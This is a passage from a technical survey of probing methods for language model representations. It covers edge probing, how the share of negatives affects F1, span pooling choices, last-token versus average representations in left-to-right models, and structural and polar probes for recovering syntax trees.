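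Liu and colleagues make one negative for each positive. For dependencies, they keep the dependent word and replace its head with a random other word from the sentence. For coreference, they keep the later of the two words and replace the earlier one with another preceding word that refers to a different entity. The word order is therefore the same in true and false coreference pairs, and the probe can't succeed just by rejecting words like "because", which don't refer to anything.

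*A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations* adds two identification tasks to the edge-probing format. In one, constituent detection, the probe predicts whether a span is a constituent. The negative example for each constituent is a random span of the same length, so the probe can't rely on length. For "the soup", the possible negatives are "waiter spilled", "spilled the", "soup because" and "because he". Some are easier to reject than others. A probe could reject "spilled the" from its last word alone, because English phrases almost never end in "the".

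The other task is mention detection, in which the probe decides whether a span refers to an entity. In "Mary goes to the market", only "Mary" and "the market" do. There are five random negative spans for every mention, to make the task harder and more realistic. In the waiter sentence, three of the 36 spans are mentions, so the real ratio is even higher, at 11 to 1.

In both tasks, the probe judges each span separately, so its judgments need not form a consistent analysis. For example, it could accept both "waiter spilled" [1, 3) and "spilled the soup" [2, 5). These spans overlap without one containing the other, so no parse tree could include both.

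### How the share of negatives changes the score

Pairing all the mentions in a sentence produces far more false pairs than true ones. If six mentions refer to three things, two mentions each, there are 15 pairs, and 12 of them are false. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) report a similar proportion for the OntoNotes coreference test set, where a probe that always predicted "false" would be right for 78.33% of pairs. Their probes' accuracy fell when they resampled the data to have equal numbers of true and false pairs.

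F1 helps only if it excludes correct negative predictions, but the usual calculation includes them here. The coreference task has two labels, "1" for coreferent and "0" for not coreferent, so predicting "0" for a non-coreferent pair counts as finding a true label. A probe that always predicts "0" would have an F1 of 78.33 averaged over both labels. jiant therefore computes F1 for this dataset on label "1" alone, which gives that probe a score of zero.

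Even this score depends on the share of negatives. The table compares two hypothetical probes, scored on the positive label. One labels every item positive. The other labels 90% of the positive items and 10% of the negative items as positive.

| Test set | Share of negatives | F1, always yes | F1, 90% probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One negative per positive | 50% | 66.7 | 90.0 |
| OntoNotes coreference | 78.3% | 35.6 | 79.6 |
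| Five negatives per positive | 83.3% | 28.6 | 75.0 |

The second probe's accuracy is 90% in every row, but its F1 falls by 15 points because the same error rate produces more false alarms when there are more negatives. A probe that scores 80 on OntoNotes coreference may therefore tell true pairs from false ones as well as a probe that scores 90 on a balanced set.

Differences like these also make it risky to compare results for the same task across papers. Zhou and colleagues create coreference negatives as Tenney and colleagues did, but they divide OntoNotes differently into training and test data and use different label lists. Their constituent data has 78 labels instead of 30. The 48 extra labels match the number of part-of-speech tags, so the data probably includes single words labelled with their tags. They also use 138 semantic-role labels instead of 66, represent each span by its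 first token, and report macro-averaged F1, which gives rare and common roles equal weight. The smaller BERT scores 26 on semantic roles in their study and 91 in Tenney and colleagues'.

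## How the probe turns a span into a prediction

To label one semantic role in the waiter sentence, the probe receives the spans for "spilled" and "the soup" and must predict ARG1, the patient. Tenney and colleagues built their probe from a few standard operations, which later studies have reused or simplified. Some of these operations discard information, and choosing different ones can affect a score more than changing the encoder does.

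### From annotated words to mixed vectors

If the tokenizer splits "spilled" in two, the annotators' spans have to become [2, 4) for the verb and [4, 6) for "the soup". To convert the spans, Tenney and colleagues' program joins the tokens into one string and aligns its characters with those of the original text, using as few insertions, deletions and substitutions as possible. It then finds the tokens that overlap with each annotated word. The new span runs from the first overlapping token to the last.

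When a token straddles the edge of a span, the span includes the whole token. For example, the annotators' scheme splits "don't" into "do" and "n't". If a tokenizer splits it into "don" and "'t" instead, the span for "do" becomes "don", and the span for "n't" becomes both "don" and "'t".

The next step combines the layers. The smaller BERT supplies 13 vectors for each token, the context-free vector at layer 0 and the output of each of its 12 layers. The probe adds them up with learned weights:

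eᵢ = γ (s₀hᵢ(0) + s₁hᵢ(1) + … + s₁₂hᵢ(12)), where s = softmax(a).

Here hᵢ(ℓ) is the vector of token i at layer ℓ. The probe learns the 13 numbers in a, which the softmax turns into weights. The single number γ scales the result. All tokens share the same weights, but each task learns its own. (Researchers also read these weights as evidence of where in the encoder a structure sits, which raises problems of its own.)

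Tenney and colleagues also tried a simpler input, the top layer's vector joined to the context-free one. With the larger BERT, constituent labelling scored 80.1 on this input and 87.0 on the mix of layers, so using only the simpler input would have underrated the encoder by almost seven points.

Learning the weights seems to matter less than including the middle layers. In *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations*, Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues replaced the learned weights with a plain average of all layers for one task, coreference. Scores fell most with the large SpanBERT encoder, but only by about one point on average.

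### From two spans to 66 probabilities

The probe then shrinks each mixed vector from 768 numbers to 256 with a linear projection:

gᵢ = Aeᵢ + b.

This makes comparisons between encoders with different vector sizes fairer. The verb and its argument have separate projections because the useful information may differ between them. For "spilled", it might be the kind of event, and for "the soup", whether the thing is animate.

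The two tokens of "the soup" now have two vectors, and the classifier needs one. Tenney and colleagues use attention pooling, a weighted average with learned weights. The probe learns a vector v, computes a score v · gᵢ for each token in the span, and applies a softmax to the scores to get weights αᵢ. The span's vector is

r = Σ αᵢgᵢ,

with the sum running over the tokens in the span. Despite its name, this operation is much more limited than attention inside the encoder, since it can't bring in anything from outside the span.

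Finally, the probe joins the two span vectors end to end and passes them through a network with one hidden layer. Leaving out some details that stabilize training, the version in Toshniwal and colleagues' study is

h = tanh(W₁[r₁; r₂] + b₁)

p = σ(W₂h + b₂),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The table follows the example through all these steps, with the smaller BERT as the encoder and 256 hidden units.

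| Stage | spilled | the soup |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors from the encoder | 2 tokens × 13 layers × 768 | 2 tokens × 13 layers × 768 |
| After mixing layers | 2 × 768 | 2 × 768 |
| After projection | 2 × 256 | 2 × 256 |
| After pooling | 256 | 256 |
| Joined | 512 for the pair | |
| Hidden layer | 256 for the pair | |
| Output | 66 probabilities, one per role label | |

The sigmoid predicts separately whether each label applies, so the 66 probabilities need not add up to one. Systems for labelling semantic roles usually apply a softmax instead, so a higher probability for one label leaves less for the others. Tenney and colleagues preferred separate probabilities because they make it easy to analyse one label or a group of labels at a time. Separate probabilities are also necessary for proto-roles, since one pair can have several labels.

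Training minimizes binary cross-entropy, which for one example is

loss = −Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

The sum runs over the labels, and y is 1 for a correct label and 0 for any other. If the probe gives ARG1 a probability of 0.9, that label adds 0.11 to the loss. A probability of 0.2 for ARG0, which is wrong here, adds 0.22. If the probe gave ARG1 a probability of only 0.1, that label would add 2.30. Training adjusts the mixing weights, projections, pooling vectors and classifier to reduce the loss, while the encoder stays frozen. Tenney and colleagues halve the size of the adjustments when the score on separate validation data stops improving, and eventually stop training.

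For semantic roles, this probe has about 540,000 trainable parameters, nearly three quarters of them in the two projections. That is far fewer than the smaller BERT's 110 million, but it may be enough for the probe to learn part of the task by itself.

The probe never receives the vectors for "because" or "waiter". It also doesn't receive the positions of its two spans, so its input doesn't directly indicate that "the soup" comes after "spilled" or that they are adjacent. If the probe uses word order or distance, it must recover them from the contextual vectors.

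### Leaner and later versions

Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, simplified the probe to limit what it could learn by itself. They removed the projection, the pooling and the hidden layer, connected the mixed vectors directly to the labels, and represented each word by its first token. With the 66 role labels of the example, such a probe would have about 100,000 trainable parameters. They also gave the verb and the argument separate layer weights. These weights sometimes differed substantially, so using one shared set can hide a difference between the spans.

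Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023) used most of the original design in *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* to evaluate BERT-like models trained on the British National Corpus. They kept the 256-number projection, the learned layer weights, the attention pooling and the separate pooling for the two spans. They left out constituent labelling because its results varied too much, and tested syntax with dependencies instead.

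### Six ways to pool a span

Toshniwal and colleagues compared attention pooling with five other ways to turn several vectors into one. To see how they differ, suppose the two tokens of "the soup" have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the attention vector v is (0, 1). In the table, e₁ and e₂ are the vectors of the span's first and last tokens. The last column gives how many numbers the result has when each token vector has 256.

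| Method | What it computes | "the soup" | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | mean of all the vectors | (0.5, 1) | 256 |
| Attention | weighted mean of all the vectors | (0.12, 1.76) | 256 |
| Max | largest value in each position | (1, 2) | 256 |
| Endpoint | [e₁; e₂] | (1, 0, 0, 2) | 512 |
| Diff-sum | [e₂ + e₁; e₂ − e₁] | (1, 2, −1, 2) | 512 |
| Coherent | parts of e₁ and e₂, plus one product | needs longer vectors | 241 |

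For attention, the scores are v · (1, 0) = 0 and v · (0, 2) = 2. The softmax gives "the" a weight of 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, and "soup" about 0.88. The result is 0.12 × (1, 0) + 0.88 × (0, 2), or about (0.12, 1.76), which is mostly the vector for "soup". A probe could learn a v that favours nouns over articles in this way.

The coherent method, which comes from work on question answering, cuts each vector into four parts. It keeps the first part of the first token's vector and the second part of the last token's, 120 numbers each. It then takes the dot product of the third part of the first token's vector and the fourth part of the last token's, giving a single number that can indicate whether the two ends belong together.

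The first three methods use every token in the span but ignore order, so swapping the vectors for "the" and "soup" would not change the result. Max pooling also does not preserve which token each number came from, and its result here, (1, 2), matches neither token's vector.

The other three use only the vectors at the span's two ends. For "spilled the soup because he slipped", endpoint pooling keeps the vectors for "spilled" and "slipped" and drops those between them, though the two it keeps are contextual and may still contain information about the soup. Diff-sum and endpoint hold the same information, because one can recover the two original vectors from their sum and difference. If their scores differ, it must be because the classifier learns more easily from one form than the other.

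### How much the choice of pooling matters

Toshniwal and colleagues tested all six methods on the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa, SpanBERT and XLNet. They trained probes for six tasks: four from the original edge-probing suite, plus constituent detection and mention detection. When the encoder was frozen, the choice of pooling method generally mattered more than the choice of encoder.

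Methods that use the ends of a span did better at detecting and labelling constituents. English phrases often have a word at the edge that indicates their type, such as "because" in "because he slipped". Averaging dilutes that word, especially in longer phrases. For coreference, methods that use the whole span did better. With the large RoBERTa, attention pooling scored 93.0 and max pooling 92.9, compared with 90.7 for endpoint pooling. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this to these methods having access to the main word of the phrase, wherever it is. In "the waiter with the tray", the main word is "waiter", but endpoint pooling would keep only "the" and "tray".

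The choice of pooling method made little difference for entities, most of which are short. For semantic roles, the coherent method performed best, with max and attention pooling very close behind. Max pooling was the safest choice overall, performing best or nearly best on most tasks.

Attention pooling is popular, but in mention detection its scores varied widely between encoders and it did worse than a plain average. This is odd because the attention vector starts at zero, which weights all tokens equally and makes attention pooling the same as averaging. Training the weights had made the probe worse, and the learned weights did not show why.

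The differences were larger for some individual labels. On the large RoBERTa, endpoint pooling found 6.1 percentage points more of the subordinate clauses than max pooling did, and about a quarter of those clauses begin with "that". But it found 15.7 points fewer of the inverted sentences, such as "notes Huang frankly", which looks like an ordinary verb phrase if judged only by its first and last words. Among semantic roles, methods that use a span's endpoints were 8.1 points worse at finding phrases of extent, like "too much" and "a lot", which share few first or last words. A ranking of how well an encoder represents each label therefore partly reflects how well the pooling method suits that label.

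On constituent labelling with a frozen encoder, average pooling trailed the best method by more than 10 points. When Toshniwal and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoders, letting their weights change along with the probe's, the gap shrank to less than half a point. Presumably a fine-tuned encoder learns to arrange its vectors so that averaging preserves the information the task needs. Probing requires a frozen encoder, which can't adapt in this way.

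A low score may therefore result from the pooling. The 10 points lost to averaging are about four times the difference between ELMo and the larger BERT on constituents in Tenney and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used attention pooling, which Toshniwal and colleagues found significantly worse than max or endpoint pooling on this task, so the original scores probably understate how much information about constituents the vectors contain.

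High scores don't have this problem, since pooling can't add information about the sentence that wasn't in the vectors. Before concluding that an encoder lacks some structure, a researcher should at least repeat the experiment with max pooling and with endpoint pooling. Even then, comparisons between tasks remain uncertain because, as Toshniwal and colleagues point out, the tasks also differ in how much training data they have.

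### Left-to-right models and the end of the span

BERT's attention runs in both directions, so even the vector for a span's first token can contain information about the rest of the span, unlike in a left-to-right model such as GPT or Llama. If the tokenizer splits "waiter" into "wait" and "er", BERT's vectors for "The", "wait" and "er" can all reflect the text that follows.

| Token | BERT | Left-to-right model |
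|---|---|---|
| The | whole sentence | The |
| wait | whole sentence | The wait |
| er | whole sentence | The waiter |

In a left-to-right model, "The" at the start of a text has the same vector whatever follows. A probe that represented spans by their first token would therefore get identical inputs for "The waiter" and "The White House", and would have to give both the same label. Using the first token of "waiter" has a similar problem. If the tokenizer splits both "waiter" and "waiting" after "wait", that token has the same vector in "The waiter" and "The waiting list". Only the last token's vector can reflect the whole phrase. Kuznetsov and Gurevych's use of the first token was reasonable for BERT, but it would be a serious mistake with Llama.

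In a left-to-right model, the last token's vector also has a limit, because it doesn't include information from later words. The waiter is the agent of the firing in "The waiter fired the cook" but the patient in "The waiter fired last week sued the restaurant". The model computes the same vectors for "The waiter fired" in both sentences, so no probe on just the spans "The waiter" and "fired" can get both roles right, however it pools them.

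Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed the effect in newer models in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, using Klafka and Ettinger's five-word sentences. They probed the final layer of two Llama models for properties such as whether the subject was animate. The probes did badly when given the representation of a word that came before the one the property described. With BERT, they did well at every position.

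On real text the handicap may be small, because sentences like the one about the fired waiter are rare and, in a pair of spans, the later one can contain information about the earlier one. In Tenney and colleagues' results, GPT averaged 84.4 and the smaller BERT model, which has a similar 12-layer architecture, averaged 86.3. But BERT was already 2.1 points ahead when the same probe got only the models' context-free vectors, where reading direction plays no part, so there is little sign that GPT lost much by processing text in one direction. This is not a clean test, because the models also had different training data.

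### First token, last token or average

There is good evidence that left-to-right models assemble a word at its last token. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that a representation of the whole word emerges there. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process in a Llama 2 model by swapping internal activations between paired inputs. In layer 1, attention carries a signal from the earlier tokens of an English word to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines that signal with the last token's own vector.

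*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports a related effect in two Llama models. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, information about the individual tokens fades in the early layers, as if the model had replaced the pieces with a single item. One of the models splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", which would be of little use by themselves.

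*Model Internal Sleuthing* cites work of this kind as its reason for using the last token of each word. This choice affects comparisons between a probe on contextual vectors and the same probe on context-free ones, where researchers often attribute the difference to context. At layer 0, the last token of "northeastern" represents only "astern", so part of the improvement in later layers comes from combining the word's tokens rather than from the rest of the sentence. Pooling all of the word's tokens in both conditions makes the comparison fairer.

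The last token's vector may also hold too little information about a name. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, extracted one vector for a name such as "Eiffel tower", fed it back into the same model without the surrounding text, and trained a prompt vector to make the model write out the name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly from the last token's vector, compared with 9% of random three-token sequences, so the models treat names differently from arbitrary strings. But the failures also mean that the last token's vector often lacked part of the name, especially when the name was rare.

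Morand and colleagues reconstructed names more accurately from the average of a name's token vectors than from the last token's vector. Even at layer 0 of Phi-2, the model they studied most closely, the average yielded 51% exact matches and the last token 33%. The average at that layer contains no information about token order, which led to errors such as "YALIT" for "ITALY". The last token did better when they used the vectors to predict a related entity, such as the country of a landmark. A probe for entity types might therefore also work better with the last token, since a type is closer to a fact about the entity than to its spelling, but their experiments did not test this.

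Other comparisons favour averaging for its consistency. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) tried the first token, the last token and the average on eight language models with a variety of prompts, and the average gave the most reliable results. It tested words in short templates like "This is a {word}", which provide little context. *PoolBench* (2026) compares up to 19 pooling strategies for left-to-right models, including the average of each word's final token and the average of all tokens inside named entities. It uses them to represent concepts in whole texts, so its results don't carry over directly to labelling a given span.

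No large comparison like the one by Toshniwal and colleagues seems to exist for spans in left-to-right models. Until one does, either the last token or the average is a defensible choice, but a result that holds for only one of them is suspect.

### Giving the model the rest of the sentence

Researchers can let tokens draw on later tokens instead of choosing the token more carefully. In *LLM2Vec*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024) converted left-to-right models into two-way ones by removing the restriction on attention, so that every token could draw on every other. This change alone usually made the vectors much worse, because the models had never learned to use later tokens. They then trained the models to predict hidden tokens from the context on both sides, which took 100 minutes on a single processor for the larger models.

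Linear probes, trained with the models frozen, predicted phrase chunks, named entities and parts of speech from the vectors. Even before conversion, the models beat DeBERTa-v3-large, a strong BERT-like model, though they were much bigger. Conversion improved the results further, by 4% to 5% for chunks. A third stage of training, meant to improve sentence vectors, made these word-level results worse than they were after the second stage.

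Conversion may make a model worse at representing earlier context. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the converted Llama could represent later words, but its accuracy on earlier ones declined with distance. The sentence-vector training helped restore that accuracy. Conversion training also changes the model's weights, so a probe's results on the converted model may not apply to the original.

This matters for Zhou and colleagues' results. They ran edge probing on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 after converting it, and represented each span by its first token. On entities it scored 70, compared with 86 for the smaller BERT. The first token may be a poor summary of a name in a model that originally combined the parts of a name at the last token. The sentence-vector training in the conversion they describe may also have done some damage. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that Llama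 3 encodes less about entities than BERT, which has about one seventieth of its parameters, particularly since BehnamGhader and colleagues' probes favoured the Llama models. Repeating the experiment with the last token, or with max pooling, would help to show how much of the gap comes from the probe.

Another method leaves the weights unchanged, which is an advantage for span probing because the probe still tests the original model. Echo embeddings, which BehnamGhader and colleagues used for comparison, give the model the same text twice and take the vectors from the second copy. The second "The waiter" comes after a complete copy of the sentence, so its vectors can reflect "spilled the soup". However, the input is twice as long and rather unnatural.

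Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, instead changed the order of the input, putting a question before the sentence so that every token of the sentence can draw on it. They trained small left-to-right models from scratch and tested them for semantic roles phrased as questions, such as "Who took a walk?" for the agent in "The dog took a long walk in the park". The probe has to find the answer itself, so it has no span to pool. It multiplies each token's vector by one learned vector to score the token as the start of the answer, and by another to score it as the end.

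Their frozen condition is less strict than edge probing's. The layers stay fixed, but the context-free token vectors can change, mainly so that the model can learn to use the marker between question and sentence. The probe is still limited because the model reads from left to right. If the question is "Who spilled something?", the model computes the vector for "The" before it reaches "waiter" or "spilled". The start score for "The" can therefore only predict that the answer is about to begin, while the end score for "waiter" can be based on the whole phrase.

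## What probes recover about parts of speech, constituents and dependencies

Probes recover most syntactic labels when given the annotated spans. Using the larger BERT model, Tenney and colleagues report F1 scores of 96.9 for parts of speech, 87.0 for constituents and 95.4 for dependencies. A probe could predict many of these labels from the words alone, so they ran three comparisons to isolate what the encoder adds.

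### What context adds to the words

The lexical baseline is the same probe trained on context-free vectors. ELMo builds these vectors from a word's characters, so they can reflect endings like the "-ed" of "slipped". Each cell of the table gives the baseline's F1, followed by the F1 of the probe on a mix of the encoder's layers.

| Encoder | Parts of speech | Constituents | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
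| ELMo | 90.4 → 96.7 | 69.1 → 84.6 | 80.4 → 93.9 |
| GPT | 88.2 → 95.0 | 65.1 → 84.6 | 77.7 → 94.1 |
| Smaller BERT | 88.4 → 96.7 | 68.4 → 86.7 | 80.1 → 95.1 |
| Larger BERT | 88.1 → 96.9 | 69.0 → 87.0 | 80.2 → 95.4 |

ELMo improves the part-of-speech score by the fewest points, but that score also had the least room to improve. ELMo closes 66% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score on parts of speech, 69% on dependencies and 50% on constituents.

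The improvement also depends on how good the baseline is. CoVe, a translation encoder that Tenney and colleagues also tested, improves on its baseline by 25.4 points on constituents, far more than ELMo does, but its final score of 81.6 is lower than ELMo's. CoVe's baseline is only 56.1 because its word vectors don't use spelling. A large gain from context can therefore reflect poor word vectors.

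For constituents, even the lexical baseline gives the probe every token in the phrase, though not their order. For "because he slipped", the probe receives all three words. The encoder adds word order and information from outside the phrase.

### How far away the useful words are

In the second comparison, Tenney and colleagues give the probe a little context by replacing its usual projection with a small convolutional network. The network computes a vector for each token from the context-free vectors of that token and its neighbours. Averaged over all tasks, this closed 72% of the gap between ELMo and its lexical baseline with one neighbour on each side, and 79% with two.

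The two-word window matched ELMo on constituents and captured 80% to 90% of ELMo's advantage on parts of speech and dependencies. Tenney and colleagues conclude that most of the information ELMo adds about constituents is local. That is a reasonable reading, but two probes with the same F1 can succeed on different phrases.

"Local" context can include much of a sentence, because the window surrounds every token in the span. For "the soup", the probe gets information from everything between "waiter" and "he". For the link between "slipped" and "spilled", the windows around the two words cover the whole waiter sentence, even though the words are five positions apart.

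The window leaves gaps in longer sentences, so the window models' F1 on dependencies fell rapidly as words got further from their heads, while ELMo's fell far less. ELMo's advantage is concentrated in long dependencies, but most dependencies are short, so the window models still did well on average.

The third comparison tests whether the encoder needs training. Tenney and colleagues kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random orthonormal matrices. Multiplying by a square orthonormal matrix rotates a vector without stretching it, so little information is lost. This random encoder clearly beat the lexical baseline. Even an untrained recurrent network mixes some information about earlier and later words into the vector at each position, and the probe can learn to decode part of it. But ELMo's trained weights accounted for over 70% of its total improvement over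 the lexical baseline.

### Finding a word's head

These scores all measure how well a probe labels links already given in the annotation. Liu and colleagues compared this task with arc prediction, in which the probe decides whether two words are linked at all. The table gives scores for the best single layer of each encoder on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of parsed newspaper text.

| Vectors | Are the two words linked? | What is the relation? |
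|---|---|---|
| Context-free (GloVe) | 74.1 | 77.5 |
| GPT | 87.0 | 94.2 |
| ELMo | 89.0 | 96.1 |
| Larger BERT | 89.6 | 96.2 |

The context-free vectors score about the same on detecting links and naming relations, although guessing would already score 50 on detecting links. Context helps much more with naming relations. The larger BERT removes 83% of the context-free vectors' errors on that task, compared with 60% on detecting links.

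Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness with constituents higher up the tree. From the larger BERT's vector for a single word, a linear probe identified the smallest constituent above the word with a score of 96. It scored 83 on the next one up and 68 on the one after that. (The context-free vectors scored 82, 54 and 41.)

A low score could mean that the vector lacks the information or that a linear probe can't extract it. To find out which, Liu and colleagues tried stronger probes on ELMo for the third constituent above a word. A linear probe scored 67.5, and adding a hidden layer raised this to 78.8. A small recurrent network that processed the sentence's vectors in order scored 85.0, with slightly fewer parameters than the hidden-layer probe. The gap was wider for identifying conjuncts, the phrases that a word like "and" joins, where the linear probe scored 38.7 and the strongest recurrent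 probe 87.1.

Liu and colleagues infer that ELMo's vectors don't contain this information, since the recurrent probe had to learn to compute it from the labels. That may be too strong, because the recurrent probe also had access to the vectors of other words. ELMo may have encoded some of the information in those vectors, which the linear probe wasn't given.

### A tree as a set of distances

Arc prediction judges each pair of words separately, so it could link "soup" to both "spilled" and "slipped" and leave "he" without any link. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, proposed the structural probe, which considers all the pairs in a sentence together.

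They describe a dependency tree by the number of links on the path between each pair of words. In the waiter sentence, "soup" and "because" are next to each other but three links apart, since the path runs through "spilled" and "slipped". Those two verbs are five positions apart but only one link apart. Two words one link apart are head and dependent, so the distances determine the tree, except for the direction of its links.

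The probe is a single matrix B, the same for every sentence. The predicted distance between words i and j is

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²,

the squared length of the difference between their vectors after multiplication by B. Training adjusts B to minimize

Σ (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ |tree distance(i, j) − d(i, j)|,

where the outer sum runs over sentences and n is the number of words in each. The division by n² stops long sentences from dominating, because they have many more pairs.

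Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked consistently better than ordinary ones. A possible reason is that squared distances can equal the number of links between words. If B places "spilled" at (0, 0), "waiter" at (1, 0) and "soup" at (0, 1), the squared distance from "waiter" to "soup" is 1 + 1 = 2, which is the number of links between them. The ordinary distance is 1.41. If every link in a sentence had length 1 and were perpendicular to all the others, squared distances would reproduce the whole tree.

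To turn predicted distances into a tree, the method finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go through the pairs from closest to furthest, adding each link unless its two words are already connected. For example, if the predicted distances are 0.9 for "spilled" and "soup", 1.1 for "waiter" and "spilled", and 1.3 for "waiter" and "soup", the procedure adds the first two links and skips the third, because "waiter" and "soup" are already connected through "spilled". An arc-prediction probe that accepted any pair closer than 1.5 would accept all three links.

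A tree over eight words always has seven links, chosen from 28 possible pairs. The usual score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of true links that appear in the recovered tree. These are some of Hewitt and Manning's results on the Penn Treebank.

| Method | UUAS |
|---|---|
| Link each word to the next | 48.9 |
| ELMo's context-free vectors | 26.8 |
| Those vectors plus an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 |
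| ELMo, first recurrent layer | 77.0 |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| Larger BERT, layer 15 | 82.5 |

Linking each word to the next is a fairly strong baseline for English, and would get four of the seven links in the waiter sentence right. The untrained layer does only somewhat better than this baseline, and its trees are mostly the same chain with simple deviations. BERT's 23-point lead over the untrained layer is better evidence of learned syntax than its score of 82.5 alone. At that score, BERT would still get three or four links wrong in a 21-word sentence.

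To find the direction of each link, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix so that the squared length of a word's transformed vector matches the word's depth, the number of links between the word and the root. Of two linked words, the shallower is the head. With the larger BERT, the word with the smallest predicted depth was the true root in 90% of sentences.

Accuracy stopped improving once the matrix B produced vectors of 64 to 128 numbers, far fewer than the 1,024 in the larger BERT's own vectors. The tree information that a linear map can recover therefore occupies a small part of the vector space.

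Hewitt and Manning say that a deep neural network would almost certainly parse better than their linear probe, but they deliberately chose a strict test. If the probe succeeds, one fixed linear map makes the geometric distance between words reflect their syntactic distance across all sentences. Failure is less informative, because an encoder could represent heads and dependents well without arranging them this way.

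### Reading the relation from an angle

Distance alone can't distinguish a subject from an object. "Waiter" and "soup" are each one link from "spilled", and they would still be if the sentence were "The soup spilled the waiter". *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) also uses direction. In the example with coordinates, the step from "spilled" to "waiter" points along one axis and the step to "soup" along the other. The paper's polar probe tests whether the step from verb to subject points the same way in every sentence, and the step from verb to object points consistently in a different direction.

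The polar probe, like the structural probe, is a single matrix. Its training combines the structural probe's distance target with a target for angles. After multiplication by the matrix, the differences between the vectors of linked words should be parallel for links with the same relation and perpendicular for links with different relations. The average difference for each relation serves as its prototype. To label a new link, the probe assigns the relation whose prototype lies on the line closest in angle to the link's difference vector. Whether that vector points in the same direction as the prototype or the opposite direction shows which word is the head.

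The two targets can conflict. In "the hot, salty soup", both adjectives modify "soup", so their steps from "soup" should point in the same direction and have length 1. That would make the distance between "hot" and "salty" 0, so the spanning tree would link them to each other. The probe can therefore satisfy both targets only approximately.

Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how often two links of the same type point in more similar directions than two links of different types. The polar probe reached 95% and the structural probe 74%, where chance is 50%. The model's vectors without a probe reached 80%, probably because words with the same part of speech have similar vectors. The polar probe was at chance on a model with random weights.

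The strictest score, the labelled attachment score, counts a link only if the pair, the direction and the relation are all correct. On the English Web Treebank, the polar probe scored 70.2 on the larger BERT, 62.9 on Llama 2 and 60.6 on Mistral. Llama 2 and Mistral each have 7 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as BERT. They process text from left to right, which presumably makes the probe miss some links, so their lower scores are only weak evidence that they encode less syntax.

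### Where tree recovery fails in newer models

Ordinary text mixes easy links with hard ones, so an average score doesn't show which links a probe gets wrong. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural and polar probes on the same three models and tested them on 80,000 generated sentences. They checked whether each recovered tree linked a verb to its subject.

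Accuracy fell most when words separated the subject from its verb. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where adverbs separate the two without adding another noun, a distance of three words was enough to lower accuracy by 40 percentage points. Accuracy in dependency labelling with ELMo fell by only 7 points over a much longer distance. The models and sentences differ, but some of the contrast probably comes from the tasks, because a labelling probe never has to choose between the true head and a nearer word.

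The polar probe also made errors on sentences with a single prepositional phrase. In "The mouse by the cat moves", it tended to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat", and it produced more wrong trees than right ones. A tree has a fixed number of links, so the extra link replaced a true one inside the phrase, such as the one between "by" and "cat". The probe did better when the nouns differed in number, as in "The mouse by the cats moves", and worse when the verb had the wrong form. People make more agreement errors in similar conditions, but they rarely misunderstand a sentence this simple. Errors were somewhat less common with BERT, which uses context from both sides.

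The probes were also less accurate when the subject and verb were deeper in the tree, even if they stayed equally close together, but distance mattered more. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the probes were best at linking "fox" to "protects", which is the most deeply embedded pair but also an adjacent one. The predictability of the words made almost no difference.

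Diego-Simón and colleagues don't settle whether the models or the probes are at fault. Most links in the probes' training data are between adjacent words, which would bias any probe towards short links. Or the models might encode syntax in a form that no linear map can recover. For future work, the researchers suggest training a probe on sentences with many long links, which would help to separate these explanations.

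Some types of link are also harder to recover than others. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained structural probes on five models, including BERT, ModernBERT and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and scored about 40 relations separately. Links within fixed expressions and links from a passive auxiliary to its verb, like "was" in "was spilled", were among the easiest. Links between clauses were the hardest, and the probes did worst on adverbial clauses, such as the one that connects "slipped" to "spilled" in the waiter sentence. Adverbial clause links are about as common in the corpus as passive auxiliary links, so rarity doesn't explain the difference between the two.

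In all five models, accuracy dropped steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. Vigneaux and colleagues modelled this as

accuracy ≈ a + b ln(distance),

with b negative, so that each doubling of the distance costs the same number of points. The formula fits negation and auxiliaries almost perfectly, but it fits other relations badly, including clauses that serve as objects ("he needs cookies" in "I think he needs cookies").

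The probe also recovered fewer links for relations whose heads had very different vectors, largely independently of distance. Vigneaux and colleagues conjecture that attention has to locate the head from the dependent, which is harder when the vectors of possible heads point in many directions. If so, the models represent a relation like "adverbial clause" less abstractly than a grammar does, and the representation depends partly on the particular words involved. None of these patterns appeared in a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words, so they seem to depend on training on ordered text.

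### Structure that the treebank doesn't mark

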